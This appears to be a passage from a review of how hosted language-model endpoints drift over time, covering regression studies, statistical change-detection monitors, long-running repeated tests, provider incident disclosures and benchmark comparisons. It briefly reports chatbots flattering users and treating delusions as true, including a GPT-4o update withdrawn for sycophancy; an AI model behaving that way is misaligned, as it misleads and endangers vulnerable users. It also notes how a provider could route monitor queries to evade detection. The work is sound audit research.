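The table gathers the main comparisons in this section. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy unless it states otherwise.

| Study | Versions | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gole and Miranskyy | GPT-3.5, March to June 2023 | 3,406 comments | −9.2 |
| Gole and Miranskyy | GPT-4, March to June 2023 | 3,406 comments | +10.2 |
| Gole and Miranskyy | GPT-3.5 fine-tuned, June to November 2023 | 3,406 comments | +0.5, not significant |
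| Li and colleagues | GPT-3.5, March to June 2023 | 287 radiology cases | +2.8 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4, March to June 2023 | 287 radiology cases | −5.9 |
| *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* | GPT-4, March to June 2023 | 75 medical cases | −13.3 |
| *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* | GPT-4, tested June 2023 and December 2024 | 191 exam questions | +5.7 |
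| Balachandran and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o | 900 image questions | +0.4 |
| *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* | Llama 3 to 3.1 | 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions | −0.6 |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4 | 615 business questions | +23.3 |
| *AutoLab* | Qwen 3.5 Plus to 3.6 Plus | 36 long tasks | −0.09 in average score |
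| *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* | Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | About 24 papers | −79 in acceptance rate |

The published record probably exaggerates how often versions get worse, because a decline is more newsworthy than no change, and nobody knows how many null results went unreported. The radiology group put the word "regression" in a title. *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 analysis of cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports*, a paper about diagnosing heart inflammation, gives one sentence to the finding that GPT-4's results in July and August 2023 agreed completely.

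Similar changes can also receive different labels. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) reported on a study that described GPT-3.5's performance on radiology exam questions as fluctuating after its accuracy fell from 71 to 58 per cent within a month. AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT does well on board-style exam but shows poor repeatability* called GPT-3.5's accuracy similar over three attempts at 150 questions, although it went from 69.3 to 60.7 per cent. That description is defensible because the fall is within the unpaired margin of error of about 11 points.

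If the oldest model passes every test, the tests can show a decline in newer models but not an improvement. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), an application passed all its tests with GPT-4-32k, the oldest model, 98 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent with a preview of GPT-4.5.

Studies that report every pair they tested give a fairer count. Three of AutoLab's four pairs improved, and in the open-weight study, which tested five updates on six benchmarks each, scores rose in 29 of 30 comparisons. But those benchmarks favour the newer model, since developers judge releases on similar tests and are unlikely to publish a version that does badly on them. Tasks that developers do not check, such as an unusual agent pipeline, may well show more declines. Selective publication cannot explain the lost answers, though. All 30 open-weight comparisons contained at least ten lost answers, including those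 in which the score rose.

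## Statistical monitors for unannounced changes

Most of the comparisons so far involved two versions that the provider had named separately. After an unannounced change, users have no separate name for querying the old version, so they can only compare the endpoint's current answers with answers saved earlier or with answers from a trusted copy of the model.

### Two samples from one endpoint

A hosted model's response to a prompt can vary from run to run, so each prompt has a probability distribution over possible responses. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that an endpoint returned the text *y* to the prompt *x* in March, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the same probability in June. For a user, the endpoint is unchanged if *P* and *Q* are equal for every prompt and text.

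Nobody outside the company can observe *P* or *Q* directly, but a user can sample answers from each and check whether the samples differ by more than two samples from the same distribution normally would. This is a two-sample test, and *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed using it to audit hosted models. The user fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5 per cent. The test's power, its chance of detecting a real change, then depends on the size of the change and the number of answers sampled.

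The reference sample determines what the test can detect. Comparing new answers with ones saved earlier from the same endpoint can show change over time. If the developer has published the weights, the user can instead run the model locally and compare its answers with a hosting company's to check whether the company serves the same model. A mismatch there doesn't show that the endpoint has changed, because it may have differed from the published model from the start.

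### Repeating benchmark questions

The most obvious monitor runs a benchmark repeatedly. DailyBench, a project by Jacob Phillips, tested five models four times a day on a version of HELM Lite, a collection of standard tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project cost $5 a day, about 25 cents per run, and that Phillips stopped after 40 days because of the expense.

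Chauvin and colleagues built a cheaper monitor of this kind to compare with their own method. It asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge, and allows only a few tokens per answer. It averages the absolute change in accuracy on each question, so gains and losses do not cancel out.

Accuracy does not change when a model switches from one wrong answer to another. Gao and colleagues add that audits of this type usually take the most likely token at every step, whereas many users sample at higher temperatures. Short answers also reveal little about how a model writes a long program or summary.

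### Comparing sampled text

Model Equality Testing compares the texts themselves, so it needs no answer key. Its measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares how similar answers are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples. For each prompt,

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are answers from *P*, *z* and *z*′ are answers from *Q*, and E is the average. The kernel function *k* scores how similar two answers are. The test averages the result over all prompts.

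Suppose a model asked to toss a coin answers "heads" 80 per cent of the time before an update and 50 per cent afterwards. Let *k* be 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two old answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability is 0.50 for two new answers, and also for an old answer and a new one. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. Without the update, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the MMD would be zero.

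This matching kernel works well when there are few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to the tools that an agent chooses, and notes that it can detect any difference in those choices given enough samples. The kernel is nearly useless for long texts, because a small sample may contain no two identical answers. Gao and colleagues therefore count the positions at which two texts have the same token. Their method needs fewer samples but can miss some differences. If one model writes "aa" and "bb" equally often, and another writes "ab" and "ba" equally often, each letter is equally common at each position, so the MMD is zero although the models never write the same text.

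In simulations, the researchers asked open-weight models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and sampled an average of ten continuations of each. The altered models either carried a watermark or had quantized weights, stored with fewer bits to save money. The test's median power to detect these changes was 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a change that may make little difference to users.

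The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. To reduce false alarms, they counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from Meta's weights at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four at Perplexity and three at Amazon. Perplexity's version of the smallest model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded the company, and the paper states that Together did not learn of the results before publication.

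These failures show that companies were serving something other than the published model, but not that any endpoint had changed over time. They still matter for benchmarks, because two researchers who test "Llama 3 8B" through different companies may be testing different systems. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes another test against a local copy, and reports that it detects more substitutions with a limited number of queries. Neither approach can check GPT or Claude against a local copy, because their weights are not published.

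### Tracking log probabilities

Sampling text is an inefficient way to learn about a model's output distribution, because each answer shows only which tokens were drawn. Some endpoints also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log probabilities. They repeat the request because rounding makes log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged.

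For each token *i*, let *āᵢ* be its average log probability in the first sample and *b̄ᵢ* its average in the second. If a token is missing from one response's list, the researchers give it the lowest value in that list. With *n* tokens in total, the statistic is the average size of the shift:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*āᵢ* − *b̄ᵢ*|

The table shows an invented example with two tokens and four requests on each date.

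| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| First date | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −2.00, −2.04, −1.96, −2.00 |
| Second date | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −1.80, −1.84, −1.76, −1.80 |
| Averages | −0.50 and −0.60 | −2.00 and −1.80 |
| Shift | 0.10 | 0.20 |

*S* is the average of 0.10 and 0.20, which is 0.15. A permutation test shows whether that is more than noise. If nothing had changed, the dates would be arbitrary labels, and any other division of the eight requests into two groups of four would be just as likely to give a large *S*. There are 70 possible divisions, including the real one. Only the real one and the same division with the dates swapped reach 0.15, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With more requests there are too many divisions to list, so the test uses a random sample of them.

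The shift in token A means that its probability fell from about 61 to 55 per cent. Someone who could see only the output token would need roughly 1,100 answers from each date to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall.

#### A test on 290 altered models

To compare the three methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some versions on between 1 and 512 conversations, deleted a fraction of the weights in others, and added random noise to the remaining versions. For each method they calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the method gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for a monitor that sends each of its prompts once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

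| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test, in and out | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The tracker is far cheaper, but it is not clearly better overall than the algebra questions, since the two intervals overlap widely. The evidence for its lead is stronger on small changes. If an AUC of 0.9 counts as reliable detection, the tracker could detect the deletion of about one weight in 1,000. The algebra questions could detect a deletion only once it reached one weight in 16, and Model Equality Testing only once it reached half the weights.

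The low figure for Model Equality Testing is consistent with its 77.4 per cent power in the earlier simulations. The simulations used quantization and watermarks, while this set contains many deliberately tiny changes, and the average depends on how many of them the researchers included. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning did.

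### Alarms on live endpoints

The tracker was cheap enough for Chauvin and colleagues to query 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour. They collected over 1.7 million responses in more than four months. They did not track every endpoint for the whole period, and the observation time across all endpoints adds up to 42.8 years.

An hourly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise more than one false alarm a day on an unchanged endpoint, and over 200 a day across 189 endpoints. To avoid this, the researchers calculated *S* each hour from the latest 24 responses and the 24 before them, and reported a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and also above 1.0.

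An *S* of 1.0 means that token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The invented example, with an *S* of 0.15, would not have triggered an alarm. The rule is therefore much less sensitive than the tracker was in the laboratory, and it could miss a change that a provider introduced gradually over several days. It probably undercounts real changes by an unknown amount.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, so it is fairer to compare rates. The seven companies that mainly host open models, either other developers' or, like DeepSeek, their own, had 34 suspected changes in 31.5 endpoint-years of observation, about 1.1 per endpoint per year. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three in 11.3 endpoint-years, about 0.3 per endpoint per year. One of the three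 was on Grok 4 at xAI and another on GPT-4o at Azure.

None of the suspected changes occurred on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself. This is some evidence that OpenAI kept its promise not to alter snapshots, but those endpoints were observed for only 6.9 years in total. If changes occur independently at a steady rate, finding none in that time is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The rule would also have missed small changes.

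The 37 alarms cannot be checked against an independent record of what the providers did. The researchers asked several companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. Two of the alarms duplicated others because the same change appeared on a free and a paid endpoint. In one case at Chutes, the tokens had new spellings but the same probabilities, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts tokens into text. The data support the claim that large shifts happen fairly often at companies hosting open models, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that undisclosed changes are pervasive.

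Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, deal with repeated testing differently. Their monitor sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline, but it raises an alarm only when the combined evidence from all the comparisons passes a threshold. In trials on a model they hosted themselves, it detected a new model version, a quantized model and a new serving program at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Such alarms are rarely confirmed, but when the monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, the company said that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

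### Inputs on which two tokens tie

Log probability tracking works only where the provider reveals log probabilities. In the tracker study, 23 per cent of responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, revealed them. Providers can also restrict access later, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

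*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes from ordinary output. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the model's first choice. Even at temperature zero, tiny rounding differences decide between the tied tokens, so more than one appears across repeated requests. After even a slight change to the weights, one token usually becomes the clear first choice and the others stop appearing.

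The theory explains why a low temperature helps. A model gives each token a score, and the temperature *τ* controls how strongly differences in score affect the choice. Suppose that only two tokens matter, that the first has probability *p*, and that an update shifts the gap between their scores by a small amount *δ*. The paper's signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how easily the best possible test can detect the update, then reduces to

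SNR² = *δ*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *τ*²

If the tokens are tied, *p* is one half at any temperature, and the ratio grows without limit as *τ* approaches zero. If one token leads, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks towards zero faster than *τ*², so the ratio also approaches zero. With tied tokens and a *δ* of 0.01, the favoured token's probability rises from 50 to 50.2 per cent at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99.99 per cent at 0.001. The researchers call this a phase transition, and prove it for any number of tokens and almost any direction of change in the weights.

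Exact ties should be extremely rare, but limited numerical precision makes them common enough to find. The researchers send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer, which they call border inputs. They then query each border input 50 times to record which tokens appear. Later they query it three more times and compare the answers with that record.

The simplest version of the test raises an alarm if any token appears in one sample but not in the other. On an unchanged model with two tied tokens, three later answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, so a single border input would give far too many false alarms. The researchers instead average the total variation distance over five border inputs. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in the two samples.

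On altered versions of nine open models, the tracker, which requires access to log probabilities, reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature zero, reached 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

On live services, the researchers found at least one border input on 102 of 131 inexpensive endpoints (78 per cent). For three of these, they had to pay for some reasoning tokens with every query. They separately checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. To filter out brief disturbances, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

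Eight endpoints met this condition. One alarm matches an entry in Together AI's changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. Two more alarms, on DeepSeek endpoints at other companies, may reflect a similar replacement, but the only evidence is that Together had announced one for the same model that month. The Together case confirms that the method works on a live service, but an alarm alone does not establish that a change was unannounced, since Together had published this one.

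The method needs a temperature at or near zero, which some newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, do not let users set. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, avoid this requirement by asking a model to choose from a short list of items such as numbers, letters or colours. Models favour different items, so the share of answers for each item acts as a fingerprint. The researchers ask five such questions 50 times each, which costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint.

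They designed the test to catch resellers that substitute one model for another, and tried it on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models they examined most closely, it was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time. But that average covers 15 substitutes for every honest endpoint, so the test could still have raised false alarms on up to 8 per cent of honest endpoints. The substitutes were also entirely different models, which are easier to detect than a small update.

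### Causes and benchmark scores

None of these monitors can identify what changed. Miao and colleagues showed this by keeping the model the same and changing its settings. With large changes, such as adding a persona or a long block of irrelevant text before the question, GPT-6 Sol failed the test every time. Even small changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, made some models fail often, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 per cent of the time. Parasail confirmed a change in its hardware, but new weights could have set off the same alarm.

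An auditor who suspects substitution can compare the answers with stored fingerprints of other models. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, this method identified the substitute almost perfectly. It works only if the substitute is among the fingerprinted models, so it helps less with an update that nobody outside the company has seen.

A detected change is also weak evidence that a benchmark score has moved. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of Llama endpoints and altered models with the difference in their accuracy on the HumanEval programming test. The MMD accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in the accuracy gaps (R² = 0.392). Some pairs had a large MMD but almost the same accuracy, often because both models failed nearly every problem in different ways, for example when one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

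The tracker is even less like a benchmark, since it observes a single token after the letter "x". A shift there could accompany a large fall on HotpotQA, a small gain or no change. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend it as a cheap first check that triggers a fuller investigation. For a researcher, that means rerunning the evaluation and comparing the new answers, question by question, with those saved before the alarm.

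A monitor can also fail to raise an alarm when the model's behaviour has changed. A provider could recognise the monitor's unusual queries and send only those to the old model, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out. Without intending to deceive anyone, it could also make a model end its answers sooner at busy times. Answers that depend on long reasoning might then get worse, but the first token would stay the same, so a monitor that checks only that token would miss the change.

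## Repeated tests of one endpoint and providers' own disclosures

A monitor can detect that an endpoint has changed without showing whether the answers have got better or worse. Researchers who repeat a full set of questions for months measure the answers directly, but this costs much more. Most of them have used aliases or not reported the exact model name, so a shift in their results does not by itself show that a provider altered a snapshot.

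### ChatGPT's answers from March to October 2023

Tu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatLog*, sent the same questions to the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` from March to October 2023. Every day they asked 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations simple enough for a five-year-old. Every month they also ran standard language tests on tasks such as detecting spam and answering questions about a passage.

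The daily answers changed suddenly on 24 March and 28 June, and otherwise stayed about level. The June change came a day after OpenAI was due to move the alias from the March snapshot (0301) to the June one. The March change is harder to explain, because OpenAI says it did not update the model before June. It gives some support to the forum participant's claim, made without measurements, that `gpt-3.5-turbo` was a live model that spring. A change in how the researchers collected the answers could also have caused it. Querying 0301 by name on the same days would have separated the two explanations.

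The monthly scores changed little. Only 2 of 120 month-to-month changes reached 5 percentage points, one on the spam test and one on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Yet the same period includes the switch between snapshots that lowered GPT-3.5's score in the HotpotQA agent by 8.8 points.

Differences in scoring probably explain part of the contrast. When a reply was a full sentence instead of a label, Tu and colleagues extracted the label with fixed rules or by hand, and they excluded replies that contained no label. A model that became wordier would therefore lose few or no points, whereas the HotpotQA agent counted every reply it couldn't parse as wrong. ChatLog's small shifts suggest that GPT-3.5 stayed about as accurate on these tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether a program could still read its output.

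The researchers also compared their March results with another team's published January figures for ChatGPT. This time 7 of 20 scores differed by at least 5 points. Humour detection fell from 86.5 to 74.9, for example, while detection of aggressive comments rose from 69.1 to 75.9. But OpenAI did not offer `gpt-3.5-turbo` until March, so the January figures came from a different service as well as a different team. Some tests were also small. On WNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, a fall from 81.7 to 71.8 per cent amounts to 7 questions out of 71. The researchers suggested that the model had picked up false knowledge from conversations with users, but had no direct evidence.

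### Eighteen months of band-gap predictions

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, repeated one test on several GPT models over 18 months, ending in December 2025. They gave each model the chemical formula of a compound and asked for its band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through the material. They report the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) in electronvolts (eV). The last column below converts their percentages into eV.

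| Model | Average error | Largest deviation from that average | Deviation in eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% | 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned GPT | 0.84 eV | 13% | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% | 0.8 |

The percentages measure how much the size of the error changed, not how many answers changed. GPT-4's 9 per cent means that on its most unusual test date, its error was about 1.2 or 1.4 eV instead of 1.3. Because each percentage is the largest deviation on any test date, it tends to grow with the number of dates, even if the model stays the same.

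Venugopal and colleagues give no null test for these figures, so it is unclear how much of the variation is noise. They asked about each compound ten times and used the most common answer, which helps, but they found that numerical answers remained inconsistent from run to run. Squaring the errors also makes the measure sensitive to a few extreme answers. In their main test set of about 7,700 compounds, a single answer wrong by 100 eV would raise the error from 1.3 to 1.7 eV. The fine-tuned model is the closest thing to a control, since a new OpenAI release should not alter a model that a customer has already trained. Its error varied by about as many electronvolts as GPT-4's, so GPT-4's variation may well be noise too.

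GPT-4o's 43 per cent is harder to dismiss. The researchers attribute it to an "undocumented" endpoint change on 20 November 2024, but they cite OpenAI's own page on GPT-4o's versions, which lists a new snapshot with that date. Releasing a snapshot should not affect users of an older one. The paper does not print the exact model names, so the researchers may have used an alias that moved to the new snapshot, or a dated name that should have stayed fixed. The result would count against OpenAI's promise only if they used a dated name.

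### A reversal under one GPT-5 name

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how chatbots respond to a user slipping into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. In one, the user has slept for two hours and believes the lifts in his building stop at whichever floor he thinks of. Graders scored each reply for four helpful behaviours, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They gave each instance 1 to 3 points depending on its strength.

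Kirgis and colleagues used `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an alias that, according to OpenAI, pointed to the GPT-5 snapshot then running in ChatGPT. In mid-August 2025 its harmful score was about ten times its helpful score. By early October the helpful score was higher. GPT-5 itself graded the replies for this comparison, and the researchers describe the October gap as similar in size to the August one. Their human graders also gave the October replies a higher helpful score, but found a smaller gap, with 5.05 helpful points per turn against 1.95 harmful ones.

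The August figures came from an earlier run of SpiralBench, the benchmark on which the study was based, so the test itself could have changed. The best evidence against this is that the researchers also retested `chatgpt-4o-latest`, and its scores stayed about level. A stricter grader or a more cautious simulated user should have affected both models. However, GPT-4o is an imperfect control because its replies were so overwhelmingly harmful (12.70 points against 0.29 in October) that a modest change in the test might not have shown in its scores.

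OpenAI later disclosed a change that probably explains at least part of the reversal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, and that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. If the October tests followed the update, the alias had probably moved to a model that OpenAI had trained to handle almost exactly this kind of conversation better. Neither source links the update to the reversal, and some of the improvement may have come earlier.

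Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing does little good if the deployed model can behave differently the next day under the same version. Their result supports this worry for aliases, but it does not show that a fixed version changed, because they tested a name that OpenAI had said would follow ChatGPT.

### GPT-4o's fall to exactly zero

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports that `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` behaved completely differently in May and June 2026, and infers that OpenAI had silently updated it. If so, OpenAI broke its promise to keep snapshots fixed, which makes this claim more serious. The log probability tracker, however, had detected no change on OpenAI's own endpoints in 2025.

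In this experiment, a program gave a weight to each of 11 prompting strategies, such as reasoning from first principles or using analogies. In every round it picked a strategy at random, favouring those with more weight. DeepSeek's chat model then answered a task twice, once with the chosen strategy and once with a standard step-by-step prompt, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The program raised the strategy's weight by 8 per cent if its answer won and lowered it by 4 per cent if its answer lost.

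Liu wanted to know whether practice on one kind of task affects the strategies that the program favours on another. Let **w**_V be the list of 11 weights after 30 rounds of visual tasks, which the program presented as text, and **w**_TV the list when the program had first practised on ordinary text tasks. The coupling coefficient is

γ = ‖**w**_TV − **w**_V‖ / ‖**w**_V‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. In May, γ averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June it was exactly zero in all eight. The coefficient for the opposite order, with visual tasks first, also fell to zero, from 1.09. Liu calls a silent update the only plausible explanation.

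The formula gives reason to doubt a γ of exactly zero, which requires all 11 weights to be identical in both lists. The program picks strategies at random and DeepSeek's answers vary, so the two lists should differ at least slightly whatever the judge prefers. Even if the judge always chose the standard prompt, different weights would fall in different runs. Thirty rounds are also too few for the weights to reach the program's minimum, where they might coincide.

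More likely, the weights never changed, because the program received no usable verdicts. A failed connection, an exhausted account or a parser that could not read the replies would cause this. Liu's results for other judges also suggest this explanation. The last column below is derived from Liu's reported averages.

| Judge | Runs | Runs at zero | Average γ of the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May | 8 | 0 | 1.18 |
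| GPT-4o, June | 8 | 8 | none left |
| Qwen on DashScope, smaller batch | 10 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Qwen on DashScope, larger batch | 30 | 25 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek, judging its own answers | 30 | 29 | 1.0 |

The runs that did not give zero averaged about 1, whichever model acted as judge. This looks like a mixture of runs that worked and runs that failed. An OpenAI update could not explain the zeros from Qwen and DeepSeek. Liu suggests that DeepSeek may be too poor a judge to tell the answers apart, but random judgements would still change the weights.

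Two other results in the same paper weaken the case that OpenAI updated the snapshot. In a separate test with GPT-4o, the accuracy and the spread of the weights were both zero, and Liu excluded the result as a "data artifact". A spread of zero means that all 11 weights were equal, as expected if the program had never updated them. On 27 June, the effect returned under the same snapshot name, with γ at 0.99 in one test and 1.25 in another. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to reverse the change within weeks.

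The June test that failed and the later one that succeeded used different services. Liu sent the May and earlier June requests through api2d, a proxy that passes requests on, and those of 27 June through DMXAPI. The paper calls the DMXAPI test a replication on the official API, but says elsewhere that no such replication was attempted. The proxy may have failed in June, or served another model under GPT-4o's name. GPT-4o might also have started to word its verdicts in a way the program could not read, as earlier GPT models did with their answers in the HotpotQA agent. That would be real drift, but it would not show that the model's preferences had changed.

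Liu could settle much of this from saved data. If the stored June weights still equal their starting values, the program made no updates. The judge's raw replies, if Liu kept them, would show whether the program had received errors, unreadable text or ordinary verdicts. To test the snapshot itself, Liu could send the same pairs of answers to api2d, DMXAPI and OpenAI on the same day, and compare the verdicts pair by pair with those from May. If the verdicts differed only at api2d, that would suggest the proxy was responsible. If they differed at all three by more than they do in a null test, that would be good evidence that OpenAI had changed the snapshot. This comparison is possible only until OpenAI retires its remaining GPT-4o snapshots in January 2027.

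### What providers have disclosed

Providers can see the causes that outsiders have to guess at. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated complaints about Claude Code, its program for writing software with Claude. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
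| Fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic reduced the default effort from high to medium because the program sometimes seemed to freeze while the model was thinking, and it explained the change to users in the program. The fault came from an attempt to save money on sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software should have deleted the model's old reasoning once, but it deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits. The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer.

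None of these changes affected the API or the models' weights. A researcher who queried Opus 4.6 through the API in early April would have found nothing wrong, even though Claude Code's users were right that their results had got worse.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problems at first. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction to write less, but a broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3 per cent drop. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the deletion fault hard to reproduce. The three changes also reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the causes.

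An earlier series of faults did reach the API. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), states that one fault degraded some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025 and grew worse from 29 August. Another affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic later found that one of the faults had also affected Claude Opus 3. The company opened the incident in early September, about a month after the first fault began. It said it never deliberately lowers quality in response to demand.

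InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults, one of which began on 5 August and affected 16 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. If the model normally answered 80 per cent of a test's questions correctly, and every affected answer was wrong, it would have scored about 67 per cent on a test run entirely in that hour. If the fault had affected only 1 per cent of requests, the score would have dropped by less than a percentage point, too little for most evaluations to detect.

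Kirgis and colleagues recount that in April 2025 a new version of GPT-4o flattered its users so heavily that many found it unusable. OpenAI reversed the update after a week because of this behaviour. Anthropic, by contrast, attributed its 2025 incident to infrastructure faults.

### Weighing complaints, repeated tests and disclosures

User complaints can reveal problems that a provider's tests miss, as they did with Claude Code, because users try far more tasks than any evaluation covers. But complaints reflect users' preferences as well as the model's quality. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested that it was colder. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests that autumn, GPT-5 scored 2.26 harmful points per turn in ChatGPT and GPT-4o scored 7.40, so users may partly have missed flattery that the researchers counted as harmful. Complaints are also hard to tell apart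 from normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic could not at first do so when it began looking into the Claude Code reports in early March.

A repeated test can confirm that answers have changed and show in which direction, provided that the researcher knows how much they vary when nothing has changed. To check a complaint, the test must also access the model in the same way as the people who complained. In the October tests, GPT-4o had 12.70 harmful points per turn through the API but 7.40 in ChatGPT, where OpenAI may add instructions, filters and routing. An API test could therefore fail to reproduce a correct complaint about ChatGPT.

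Providers' disclosures are the best evidence of why a model's behaviour changed, since only the provider has the logs and the code. But they are voluntary, and outsiders can seldom check a company's claim that the API was unaffected or that it did not lower quality on purpose. A lack of disclosures may mean only that the company found nothing or chose not to publish what it found. Disclosures are more useful to researchers who have saved their outputs. For example, a researcher who had recorded the time of every request to Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could have picked out the answers from the affected dates, rerun those questions after the repair, and measured how much the answers had changed beyond ordinary run-to-run variation.

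## What drift does to published benchmark comparisons

A results table often combines scores that different researchers measured months apart. If they used different snapshots of a hosted model, the gap between two scores reflects differences between the snapshots as well as between the methods.

### Separating the method from the snapshot

Suppose that an older paper tested method A on an old snapshot, and a newer paper tests method B on a new one. Let *S*(A, old) be method A's score on the old snapshot, and likewise for the other combinations. The gap between the two published scores has three parts:

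*S*(B, new) − *S*(A, old) = method effect + snapshot effect + interaction

The method effect, *S*(B, old) − *S*(A, old), is B's lead on the old snapshot. The snapshot effect, *S*(A, new) − *S*(A, old), is the drift in A's score. The interaction is B's lead on the new snapshot minus its lead on the old one, which is zero if the update changes both methods' scores equally.

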